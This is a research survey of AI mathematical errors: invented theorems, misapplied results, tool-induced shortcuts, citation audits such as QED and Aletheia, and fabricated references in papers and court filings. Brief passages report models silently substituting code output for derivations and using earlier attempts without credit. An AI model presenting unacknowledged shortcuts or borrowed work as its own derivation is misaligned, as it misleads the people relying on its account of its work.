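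The number of failures also depended on the grader. Gemini passed 32.5% of o3's proofs, leaving 135 failures to classify; DeepSeek-R1 passed 46.5%, leaving 107; and ByteDance's Doubao passed 63.5%, leaving 73. All three graders ranked the two Gemini models highest, so bias toward its own family does not alone explain Gemini's ranking.

Guo and colleagues also told models to avoid the word "obvious" and to prove any non-trivial theorem they used. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 28% for Doubao, but fell from 21% to 20.5% for o4-mini and from 37% to 32.5% for the newer DeepSeek-R1. If models had skipped steps only to save space, the instruction should have helped more.

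### Invented frameworks and invented theorems

*Where Deduction Breaks Down*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, tested five models on research-level problems rather than exercises, with 100 runs per problem. The strongest model solved at most 24% of problems in one attempt and 39% in three. If every problem had a 24% chance of success, three attempts would solve 1 − 0.76³, or 56%. The lower figure of 39% means the successes were concentrated on some of the problems.

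Experts annotated selected failures and identified two main kinds of error. In "framework hallucination", a model invents a theory that does not apply to the problem and reasons coherently within it. In "fabricating theorems", it cites results that don't exist, with authors' names and theorem numbers. These are case studies, so they don't measure how often either kind occurs.

*Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark of 25 research-level problems, describes one solution with both faults. The problem asked how many modules, a kind of algebraic structure, satisfy three conditions. The model committed framework hallucination by recasting the question in terms of an inapplicable theory of "generalized scales", treating two of the conditions as the definition of a "basic scale". It then counted the structures using "M. Getz, Theorem 4.14 on Generalized Scales",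 a fabricated theorem with a fictitious author. Its answer was 2²⁹⁹, a 91-digit number. The correct answer, given on Surge AI's *Millenium-Bench* page, is 1,205.

An annotator who labelled only the first error would record the false framework but not the fabricated theorem. This may happen often, since *EternalMath* (2026) reports that errors in research-level mathematics rarely occur alone. When models lacked a specialised theorem, they often made up an intuitive lemma in its place.

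### What a trace can add

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) studies models that can run code as they work, and defines "tool-induced myopia" as substituting a program's output for a derivation. In the cosine problem, a model might run the sequence from a thousand starting values, get 0.739 each time and claim that it converges from every starting value. The computation would be correct, but the claim would be an unsupported premise, resting only on the program's output. Proving convergence and then using code to find the limit would not count as myopia.

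Fatahi Bayat and colleagues gave seven commercial models 1,000 competition problems, with and without a Python tool. The tool raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. GPT-5 then compared pairs of solutions with correct final answers and preferred the one written without the tool in 52.4% of cases on average. It preferred the tool-assisted solutions from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, so the researchers' claim that reasoning "consistently deteriorates" is too strong. The change in error types was clearer. With the tool, arithmetic errors became rarer, while logic, assumption and creativity errors increased in nearly all cases.

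The researchers also read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model, all with correct answers, and found myopia in 38 of 70 (54.3%). In weaker models, it was often visible in phrases such as "one numerically finds". GPT-5 tended to substitute code output without saying so, which made the record of its tool calls better evidence than its wording.

A full trace can also show where an error entered. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors into eleven types in three groups: the trace departs from the task, the reasoning in the trace is unsound, or the output departs from the trace. The third group was the most frequent in 60 hand-annotated traces from DeepSeek-R1. An annotator with only the finished diagram could see that it was wrong, but not whether it departed from the trace. The paper studies software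 diagrams, but its scheme would also apply to proofs.

Mahdavi and colleagues looked at traces from DeepSeek and Gemini and concluded that many unverified claims in proofs arose because the model struggled to decide which calculations to include in its solution. These claims are still unsupported in the solution, but some of the missing work may be in the trace.

*Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* reports 11 failures in 45 attempts at competition problems. In eight of them, the approach was correct but the model hit its length limit. Someone who saw only the missing or wrong answer could easily have blamed bad reasoning.

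Traces also contain ideas that the model later abandons. If the model recalls a formula incorrectly, then detects the error and drops the formula, the hallucination appears only in the trace, not in the solution. So a hallucination rate per trace, like Epoch AI's 75%, will tend to be higher than a rate per finished proof.

### Matching the schemes to the five faults

The table shows the label that each scheme's definitions suggest for each of the five faults in this report. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues adopted Petrov and colleagues' four error types and added myopia.

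| Scheme | Fabricated citation | Unsupported citation | Misapplied theorem | Unsupported premise | Attribution failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | Assumption | Assumption | Logic or assumption | Logic or assumption | None |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | Inventing wrong facts | Inventing wrong facts, if the theorem does not exist | No clear label | Proposal without verification | None |
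| Guo and colleagues | Others | Others | Hidden assumption | Vague argument or incomplete proof | None |
| *Where Deduction Breaks Down* | Fabricating theorems | Fabricating theorems, if the theorem does not exist | Framework hallucination, in part | Framework hallucination, in part | None |
| *EternalMath* | Logical hallucination | No clear label | Over-generalization or conceptual misstep | Logical hallucination, if the claim is false | None |
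| Banerjee and Bhattacharjee | Citation fabrication | Citation fabrication | Premise smuggling | Premise smuggling | None |
| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues | Assumption | Assumption | Logic or assumption | Tool-induced myopia, if code output replaces the proof | None |

None of the annotation schemes separates citations of invented sources from citations of real sources that don't support the claim. ChatGPT attributed a non-existent theorem to a real paper by Guth, and the schemes would count this the same as a theorem from an invented paper. These studies therefore can't show how many bad citations would be caught by simply checking that the source exists.

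The schemes also differ on whether misapplied theorems and unsupported premises belong in separate categories. Guo and colleagues separate them, while Banerjee and Bhattacharjee combine them, as do Kong and colleagues, who label both "assumption errors". None of the schemes has a label for attribution failure, because they all classify mistakes in the reasoning.

Comparisons are safest within one study, where the same annotators applied the same rules. Examples are the ranking of error types in Mahdavi and colleagues' five models and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' results with and without code. Rates from different studies often have different denominators. In *IMProofBench* (2025), human graders found fundamental misunderstandings in 10% of all solutions to research-level problems, while the 54.3% rate for tool-induced myopia comes only from solutions that researchers had picked as suspicious.

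Even identical labels may not be comparable across studies. Petrov and colleagues count a logic error when a human judge identifies it as the first mistake in an olympiad solution, while Fatahi Bayat and colleagues count one when GPT-5 finds it anywhere in a solution whose final answer is correct.

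## Automatic audits of citations and uncited claims in AI proofs

The annotation schemes put invented sources and misquoted real ones under the same label. A program that checks each reference in a proof can distinguish the two, and it costs far less than a panel of referees. Finding claims that should have had a reference is much harder to automate, because the program has nothing to look up.

### The steps of an audit

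A full audit of a proof has five steps.

1. Extract every reference, including theorems that the text only names, as in "by Brouwer's theorem".
2. Find each source and compare its title, authors and year with the reference.
3. Open the source at the stated place and compare its statement with the one in the proof.
4. Check that each condition of the theorem holds for the objects in the proof.
5. Search the rest of the text for essential claims with neither a proof nor a source.

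Step 2 relies mostly on databases. Step 3 needs the text of the source and a fairly precise location within it. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) warns that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search off, often gives a plausible but wrong location for a theorem. The source may still support the claim when the theorem number is wrong, so an auditor has to search the rest of the source before rejecting the citation.

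For step 4, *Sparse coloring for isosceles-free grids* (2026), a case study of a proof written with the coding agent Codex, suggests recording five items each time a proof applies a theorem. For the sound cosine proof, the record would look like this:

- **Object:** the cosine on [0, 1].
- **Parameters:** q = sin 1, about 0.841, which is an upper bound on the size of the slope.
- **Where the proof checks the conditions:** its first two steps.
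- **Direct conclusion:** the sequence converges from every start in [0, 1].
- **Transfer to the task:** every real start leads into [0, 1] within two steps.

The last item matters because a proof can quote and apply a theorem correctly and still not reach the result it needs. In the case study, the proof applied a theorem to a padded version of its graph. The repaired proof applied the theorem to the original graph, using that graph's maximum degree. The five items come from this single project, so there is no evidence yet that recording them reduces errors elsewhere.

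Checking conditions too literally can also raise false alarms. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a checker on AI answers to a First Proof question about semisimple Lie groups. For that question, mathematicians conventionally assume that such a group consists of matrices, although the general definition allows others. A checker that doesn't apply this convention can report the missing assumption as the flaw in a faulty proof and miss the real error. To avoid this, the researchers added the assumption to the proof before the test.

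### A scheme with four failure modes

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built one program for the citations in a proof and another for the uncited claims. They started from the contributors' comments on First Proof's ungraded February questions and sorted the failures into four modes:

- **Citation fabrication:** the model invents a paper, a lemma or an attribution. This includes a non-existent lemma credited to a real paper.
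- **Premise smuggling:** the model relies on an unsupported premise.
- **Silent reformulation:** the model solves an easier problem than the one set. One question asked for a random process with a given long-run distribution and ruled out trivial constructions. The model used the Metropolis–Hastings method, which builds the process from the target distribution itself.
- **Local-to-global gap:** the model handles each part correctly but never shows that the parts fit together. In one case it smoothed a surface near every corner without checking that the smoothings agreed where they overlapped.

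Neither program can detect the last two modes. To test the programs on the other two, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee gave Gemini 2.5 Flash three of the questions, three times each. One run failed, and the other eight produced wrong proofs. Five gave the wrong yes-or-no answer, and three had substantial gaps. They picked these questions because the comments described invented citations or smuggled premises, so the error rates do not apply to research mathematics in general.

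### Matching 22 citations

The citation program uses a language model to extract the references from a proof. It then looks up each one on the preprint server arXiv and takes the top three hits. It labels a reference "verified" if any author's surname appears in a hit, or if at least half the words of the title match. It leaves the rest for a person to check.

| | Quantum field measure (3 proofs) | Integral in representation theory (2 proofs) | Algebraic topology (3 proofs) | Total |
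|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations extracted | 6 | 4 | 12 | 22 |
| Matched | 5 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| Unresolved | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Sentences with a suspect phrase | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Confirmed as smuggled premises | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Proofs caught | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 8 |

Five of the six unresolved citations came from the algebraic topology question. In First Proof's own trials, stronger models had invented lemmas and a paper when answering that question. One unresolved citation was to 2009 lecture notes by "HillHopkins", which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee could not find. They did not count it as fabricated because it could have been a garbled reference to a real work.

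The "verified" label is also weak evidence that a cited work exists. One reference passed even though it listed D. C. Ravenel as J. H. Ravenel. The program matched citations of Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika to an unrelated preprint and, in one case, to a paper on gravitational waves whose author shared a surname with one of them. The cited works do exist, but the label was right only by luck. An invented paper attributed to a real mathematician would probably pass too.

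The audit confirmed no fabrications, but even if all 16 matches are correct, the fabrication rate could be anywhere from 0 to 27%, depending on the six unresolved citations. The program also never compared a quoted theorem with its source, so it did not test for unsupported citations.

### Searching for smuggled premises

The second program, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call a premise audit, splits a proof into sentences and searches them for phrases that often accompany an unproved claim. Some of these phrases call a claim "classical", "well-known" or a "fundamental result", while others, such as "clearly" and "trivially", present a step as too easy to need a proof. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then judges each flagged sentence using 300 characters of the surrounding text. It confirms a smuggled premise only if the claim is non-trivial, the argument depends on it, and the visible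 text contains neither a proof nor a citation. Since 300 characters is only a few lines, the judge's input leaves out any proof given on an earlier page.

The phrase search flagged six sentences. The judge confirmed five and crashed on the sixth, which called an elementary fact well-known. One author had already read all eight proofs and found a smuggled premise in each. Judged against that reading, all five confirmed flags were correct. They caught four of the eight proofs, since two flags were in the same proof.

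These samples are too small to say much about the program's accuracy. One common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate p that satisfies

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the sample size. For five right out of five, the lower end is 5/(5 + 1.96²), so the 95% interval for the share of correct flags runs from 57% to 100%. For four out of eight, the interval for the share of proofs caught runs from 22% to 78%. The formula also assumes independent cases, but these came from only three questions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

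The perfect score for correct flags has another weakness, because all eight proofs in the sample contained a smuggled premise. A program that flagged every proof would have been right each time and missed none. To measure false alarms, researchers would need to run the audit on sound proofs that use words like "standard" for results that really are standard.

### Why misapplied theorems escaped

The four proofs that the audit missed contained none of the listed phrases where the error occurred. One was the proof that used the formula of Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika without accounting for the twist. Two others applied results about the slice filtration, a way of breaking up objects in algebraic topology, unchanged from the classical setting to a more general one. The last expanded a power of a shifted quantum field with the ordinary binomial formula, which needs extra correction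 terms in three dimensions.

A phrase search cannot find such errors because a wrong application of a theorem reads just like a right one. "By Banach's theorem, the sequence converges" is worded the same whether the proof concerns [0, 1] or the whole real line. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest an additional pass that compares each named theorem's conditions with the proof, and they estimate that it would have caught three of the four. It would still miss the binomial step, which names no theorem. They have not built this pass, and it would have to do the reasoning that the original model got wrong.

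The standard they used to score the audit is uncertain. The reader who set it knew from First Proof's comments what kind of error to expect on each question, and the scoring also required judgement. In one of the five flags scored "correct", the flagged sentence described a claim about the poles of a certain function as a "fundamental result". But the reader's notes place the smuggled premise in the next inference, where the model assumed that nothing could cancel those poles. A stricter reader might have scored that flag as a near miss.

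### How often models appeal to known results

Eight proofs on selected questions can't show how common appeals to authority are, but Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) counted them on a random sample in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They built OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, drew 200 papers from it and took one conjecture from each. OpenAI models then tried to prove or refute the conjectures in three passes, with unresolved conjectures going on to the next.

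| | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
| Conjectures attempted | 200 | 118 | 92 |
| Web search | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Material supplied | Whole paper | Extracted context and first attempt | Extracted context and both attempts |
| Median citations per response | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean citations per response | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
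| Share that were named results | 20% | About 60% | About 60% |

The count includes any explicit reference to an outside work, theorem or construction, except the paper that posed the conjecture. In the first pass, 29% of the citations were to preprints and 24% to journal articles or other papers. In the later passes, the models mostly cited theorems by name, and the remaining citations were to constructions, formulas and criteria.

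Responses named more results after the first pass, so the shift to named results is more than a side effect of losing the papers. Multiplying the shares by the means gives about 0.7 named results per response in the first pass, 1.7 in the second and 1.3 in the third. An auditor can check less from a theorem's name than from a full reference, because there is no title to match or page to open.

The loss of web search may not explain this shift, because nearly everything else changed as well. The models were different, they had less of the original paper, and they were given only the conjectures that earlier passes had failed to settle. The prompts also differed. Under the first prompt, the model had to give the authors, title and exact statement of every outside result, and return "unresolved" if any step relied on a claim it had neither proved nor cited. The later prompts left out these instructions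 and added one not to discuss the literature status of the conjecture.

Jenne and colleagues suggest that a model may be less inclined to cite a paper when it can't look the paper up. That would be a mild form of caution, but their study can't separate this explanation from the others. Niimi's prompt, by contrast, required volume and page numbers from memory, and the models supplied false ones.

The researchers also did not check whether the citations were accurate. A response that cites two invented theorems gets the same count as one that cites two real ones, so these figures show how often an audit would have something to test, not how often it would find an error.

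Asking for citations also had a drawback. The models made a median of 18 web search calls per conjecture in the first pass, and some responses read more like literature reviews than proof attempts, so the researchers turned search off in the later passes.

### Checking citations before accepting a proof

An audit can also run while a system is still working on a proof, so that the system can repair the faults. QED does this. An and colleagues added its citation checker after finding errors in what they call a high percentage of the citations from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, though they give no figure. A separate model call tests each citation in five ways:

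- The source's address works.
- The title and authors match.
- The statement is at the stated place.
- The wording is the same as in the source.
- The proof satisfies the theorem's conditions.

This covers steps 2 to 4 of the audit, and it works only because QED requires the proof-writing model to quote each theorem exactly and say where it appears. When An and colleagues dropped that requirement in a test on only two problems, the model misstated a theorem in some attempts, so its use of the theorem was invalid. In other attempts it used the theorem correctly but explained too little for an expert to check.

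To expose uncited claims, QED requires the model to tag each original step that is not routine and write it out in full, rather than relying mainly on suspect phrases. The checker rejects words such as "clearly" inside the tags and flags any difficult step that has no tag. The proof must also include a tree of subgoals that lists every condition of every cited theorem, so a condition the model forgot to check should show up as a missing branch. In one proof that needed both a lower and an upper bound, the model, working without the tags, developed the easier lower bound and only sketched the upper one.

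The checker sees the problem and the finished proof but none of the work behind it. An and colleagues found that a model tends to accept its own arguments when it checks a proof in the same session in which it wrote it. Using the same model in a separate session helped less than they had hoped, because the model still missed the kind of error it was prone to make.

With GPT-5.5 as the checker, QED accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts who had contributed the problems accepted all 17. The Wilson interval for the share of accepted proofs that are wrong is therefore 0 to 18%. This result is encouraging, but it reflects all the checks together, so the citation check's contribution is unknown, as is the number of sound proofs among the 197 rejected. QED comes with a separate verifier for proofs written elsewhere, but An and colleagues do not list a citation check in their description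 of it.

### Search changes the kind of citation error

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is a mathematics system in which one part writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that Aletheia's underlying model often produced false citations without web access. Internet access alone did not fix this. Citations with invented titles or authors became much rarer after extensive training in search and browsing, and the remaining errors were more often misquotations of real papers. The paper gives no percentages for either kind of error.

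It gives an example of each. Asked about a property of a particular pretzel knot, the model without search cited Theorem 3.1 of a paper by C. Livingston and S. Naik in *Algebraic & Geometric Topology*, with volume and page numbers. The paper does not exist. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's program might well have marked the citation "verified", because a mathematician named Livingston has written papers on knots.

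The model trained to search cited a real 1976 paper by János Galambos for a "classical result" about prime factors. List the primes that divide n in increasing order as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. The supposed result is that, for almost all n,

pⱼ > p₁ × p₂ × … × pⱼ₋₁ for every j > j₀

where j₀ is a fixed number. Feng and colleagues report that the paper contains no such result. The statement is also false. Take j₀ = 3 and any multiple of 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7. Its fourth prime is 7, which is smaller than 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. One integer in every 210 is a multiple of 210, so the exceptions are too common for the claim to hold for almost all n. A larger j₀ fails in the same way with a longer product of primes.

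An auditor who only looked up titles would flag the Livingston–Naik citation but accept the Galambos one. Training a model to search can therefore increase the share of its citations that pass a title check by more than it increases the share that are accurate.

In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia's answers to the February questions through a prompt that told Gemini to check every citation for a precise theorem number and a published or preprint source. Many of the solutions still did not meet that standard. In one, the experts' only corrections were to add theorem numbers to two citations of Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika. Gemini 2.5 Flash had misused the same authors' work on this question. Both answers cited real papers, but Flash ignored the effect of the twist, which Aletheia worked out.

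Another solution relied on an "Atiyah–Borel Localization Theorem". An expert identified it as Theorem 2.1 of a 1988 paper by Dwyer and Wilkerson and said it should be credited differently. The theorem is real, but an auditor searching for it by that name might conclude that it was invented.

The automatic review also let through a misapplied rule. A proof from one version of Aletheia used the claim that if a symmetry of order two moves every point of a space, the space's Euler characteristic is even, because it is twice that of the space obtained by pairing up the points. This doubling rule needs finiteness conditions that were never established in the proof. The model given the reviewing prompt labelled the solution fixable and rewrote it, but the experts found the rewritten version critically flawed.

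### Which faults retrieval can reach

Retrieval, which lets a model look up sources as it writes, is a popular remedy for invented mathematics. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee argue that it addresses only fabricated citations, because a model that is free to assert a false premise without citing anything will never look that premise up. Their data can't be used to test this, since they confirmed no fabrications and did not try retrieval. They are right about uncited premises, but retrieval can help somewhat more with the other faults than they allow.

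Fabricated citations are the easiest for automatic audits to catch, and Aletheia's results support this, though only after training. Retrieval can also expose unsupported citations if the system opens the source and compares the text, as QED does. The Galambos example shows that a model with search may not do this unless forced to.

Retrieval helps less with misapplied theorems. It can supply a theorem's conditions, but someone still has to show that they hold. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Re²Math*. They took 200 points in published proofs where the author had cited an outside result, hid the citation and asked models to find a theorem that would justify the step. An answer could cite any source, as long as the source supported the stated theorem and the theorem was sufficient for that step of the proof.

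The best model succeeded on 7.0% of the steps, or 14 of 200. Models passed the first test far more often, so they were often finding real theorems that did not justify the step. In one example, the step needed a result about extending certain groups to polynomials. One suitable theorem holds only for regular rings containing a given field, and only when the rank is at least 4, so a model that finds it still has to check that the proof meets both conditions.

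The 7.0% includes cases where a model found nothing useful, so it is not a rate of misapplied theorems. Lyu and colleagues made every model use the same fixed search tool instead of its own browsing, and they used a model to judge the answers. A product with better search might do better, but the same second test would still apply.

Retrieval can help with an unsupported premise only after something has identified the claim as needing a source. The first prompt used by Jenne and colleagues tried to identify such claims with an instruction, and QED identifies them with tags and a subgoal tree. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had been required to cite a source for its claim about the quantum field measure, an honest search would have found no support, because the claim is false. Without that requirement, access to the whole literature would not have helped.

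Search can find earlier work that deserves credit, but it can also find work for a model to copy. Nine of the proofs in Jenne and colleagues' study were of conjectures that a later preprint had already settled, and only three of the nine included an independent argument. A model can also fail to credit sources it already has. In the third pass, seven of the 11 proofs built on results from the earlier attempts without acknowledging them. Those attempts were in the prompt, though the prompt did not ask the model to credit them.

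## Fabricated references in published papers and court filings

Most text that models write is never audited the way QED or Aletheia's proofs were, and some of it ends up in published papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated how many references to non-existent works had entered such papers in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026). (They are a different team from Zhao, Tang and Qian, who tested models without search.) They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers and one journal archive. The servers were arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (life sciences) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The archive was PubMed Central (PMC), from which they took a random 10% of recent biomedical papers.

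### Matching 111 million titles

An audit of this size can check little more than titles. Zhao, Wang and colleagues dropped the 18.2% of references that had no title, which limits coverage of fields where authors often leave titles out. They looked up the rest in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of publications. A title counted as found if it passed any of three tests:

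- It differs from a title in the index by at most three single-character edits.
- The longer of the two titles begins or ends with the shorter one, which must have at least ten letters or digits.
- The insertions and deletions needed to turn one title into the other come to at most 10% of their combined length.

This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Re-extracting badly parsed titles cut it to 1.54%. Finally, a Google Scholar search cleared a reference if it found the work itself or at least three mentions of it elsewhere. One mention was not enough, because Google Scholar can pick up a fabricated reference from the paper that cites it.

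### Subtracting the old error rate

Some references stayed unmatched even in 2020, when nobody could have got them from ChatGPT. Most were real works with damaged titles or works missing from the indexes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues treat this earlier rate as the background error of their method and count only the excess over it:

hallucination rate in a month = unmatched rate in that month − unmatched rate in November 2022

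ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. The researchers used a regression for the comparison and held the mix of cited journals and conferences constant, so a shift towards poorly indexed journals does not count as hallucination.

For arXiv in August 2025, the excess was 0.39 percentage points. For example, a rate of 0.30% in November 2022 and 0.69% in August 2025 would give that excess. Multiplying the excess by the number of references that month gives the number of hallucinated references. The last column of the table reverses that multiplication.

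| Collection | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references | Implied references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 860,000 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 230,000 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 40,000 |
| PMC | 0.27% | 8,140 | 3.0 million |

SSRN has by far the highest rate of hallucinated citations but accounts for only 6% of the month's total of 12,738, while PMC accounts for 64%. PMC's count has to be scaled up to the full archive from a sample that averages under 300,000 references a month. Because the data stop in August, the researchers fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts to project the rest of the year. Their estimate for 2025, which includes the projected months, is 146,932 hallucinated citations, or about 12,200 a month.

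The method cannot be used to identify which particular references are fabricated. With the illustrative baseline of 0.30%, only 57% of arXiv's unmatched references would be hallucinated (the 0.39-point excess over the baseline divided by the 0.69% unmatched rate). To test such estimates, students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections, and the results were consistent with the estimates in all of them. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so this check could have revealed a large error but not a small one. It does help address the concern that indexing delays could raise the unmatched rate without any hallucination, since databases have had years to index the works cited in 2022 but only months to index the newest works cited in 2025.

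### Where the errors concentrate

Rates of hallucinated references were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Across arXiv's subfields, they rose with the estimated use of language models in writing (a correlation of 0.44). Solo authors and small teams had higher rates than large teams. Papers with hallucinated references had last authors who had published less before 2023 than those on comparable papers, by 62% on arXiv and 27% in PMC. Journal prestige made less difference. The least cited tenth of PMC journals had markedly higher rates and the most cited tenth markedly lower ones, but rates in between ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

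Few papers consist mostly of unmatched references. The share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) usually found that fewer than 1% of references at four computer science conferences were probably hallucinated. Even so, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two such references. The study's definition of a hallucinated reference includes citations of real papers with a substantially wrong author list.

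The rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Researchers who separately audited PMC, quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. That cannot fully explain the delay, because the rise began at the same time on arXiv, where preprints appear much faster. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants made it easier to generate citations automatically. But the librarian Aaron Tay checked 100 references from dedicated academic search tools and found that they almost never invent a source. If AI search did contribute, it was more likely through general chatbots.

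All these figures describe what authors published, so we can't tell from them which model produced a reference, whether it reasoned first, or how many false references authors removed before submitting. When researchers asked models for references from memory, fabrication rates reached an estimated 75%. The published rates are far lower partly because many references in a bibliography never came from a model. We can't infer from the published rates that models had become more reliable, or that reasoning made them less reliable.

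### Moderators, editors and reviewers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues also obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, the hallucination rate in rejected submissions was 2.2%, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. That ratio implies a rate of 0.49% for accepted papers, not 0.39%, so the comparison probably uses a slightly different calculation. Since arXiv accepts far more submissions than it rejects, an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent citations still appeared in accepted papers. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they may have rejected many of the rejected papers for other faults.

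The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The estimate shows how rarely editing and peer review corrected references in papers that were published. It excludes preprints that no journal had published, so it doesn't measure how often journals rejected such papers.

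*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) includes a test set of 807 citations from 647 submissions that the ICLR 2026 chairs rejected for fabricated references. That is an average of about 1.2 citations per submission, which is consistent with the finding that most affected papers contain only a few fabricated references.

### Why a missing match proves little

In the first version of his audit, in January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of language models led to no real work. He had to withdraw this headline result because of matching errors. In the November version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), he traced most of that figure to his own software. It had read the references from PDF files, where spaces often disappeared, so it joined a paper's DOI, the identifier that publishers assign, to the words after it and reported that the DOI did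 not exist. It also recovered no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Of the 939 citations it had flagged as phantoms, 652 led to the cited work, and none was a confirmed fabrication.

İlter then read the bibliographies from the authors' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. An AI assistant helped prepare the verdicts, and no second person checked them independently. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers. This may still fit the thin spread in the larger audit, because those papers had 336 and 194 references, so only about 2% of each bibliography was fabricated.

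The larger audit is less exposed to İlter's original problem, because an extraction error that occurs equally often before and after ChatGPT cancels in the subtraction. Its matching rules still involve compromises:

- **Typing errors.** Allowing three edits forgives most misprints, but it also treats "Deep learning on graphs" and "Deep learning on groups" as the same title.
- **Non-English sources.** Authors may cite an article by its original title or by a translation that no database contains. For PMC, the researchers therefore excluded references to any journal or other venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. That rule would also exclude most invented journals.
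- **Incomplete indexes.** Databases often lack theses, workshop papers and technical reports. Of the 326 doubtful references that İlter reviewed, 19 were real works missing from the indexes he used, and another 79 were sources such as blog posts and theses.

Fabricated references can also pass a title check. Nine of İlter's 13 were what he calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cited the Self-Refine paper with the correct arXiv number but listed made-up authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Looking up the number would seem to confirm the reference. It would probably pass the larger audit too, because its title begins with the real one.

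### How well detectors separate real from fake

*CiteAudit* is a benchmark for programs that check references. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, assembled 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations. They found 467 of the fakes in actual manuscripts and made the other 2,500 by altering real references:

- 1,000 have a false title, made by replacing a technical term, paraphrasing the title or inventing a new one.
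- 1,000 have false authors, with names added, removed, altered or wholly invented.
- 500 have a wrong venue, year or identifier.

"Fake" here covers more than "fabricated" does in this report. It includes faulty references to real papers, such as those with one author missing, and people made such mistakes long before language models.

The researchers tested general models, the commercial detector GPTZero and their own system. Their system extracts the details of each reference, searches the web and scholarly databases, and uses a model to compare the results under fixed rules. The table shows the share of fake references each detector caught and the share of real ones it wrongly flagged, calculated from the researchers' counts.

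| Detector | Altered references: fakes caught | Altered references: real ones flagged | Manuscripts: fakes caught | Manuscripts: real ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| *CiteAudit*'s system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |

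Shi and colleagues argue that the altered references are a good substitute for natural ones, partly because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both sets. The false alarms don't support their argument, since GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the real references in the first set but nearly half in the second. They also found that general models did not reliably search even when told to, which may explain some of the erratic results.

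Even the best detector would produce mostly false alarms on ordinary papers. In the manuscript set, 14% of the references are fake, but the arXiv estimate is only 0.39%. At that rate, *CiteAudit* would catch about 371 of the 390 fakes in 100,000 references, but it would also flag about 5,140 real ones, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found a similar share in real bibliographies. The researchers checked suspect references by hand and confirmed 30 of 464, or 6.5%, as hallucinated. They confirmed only clear cases, so the true share may be higher. One of the 30 had a real title and the right conference, but every author was wrong and no paper started on the page it gave.

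### Court filings

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about invented material, usually citations of cases that do not exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had roughly tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company Vaquill. Charlotin includes a decision only if it finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content, though he makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list omits false citations that no court noticed and does not count all filings, so it gives no error rate. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more often.

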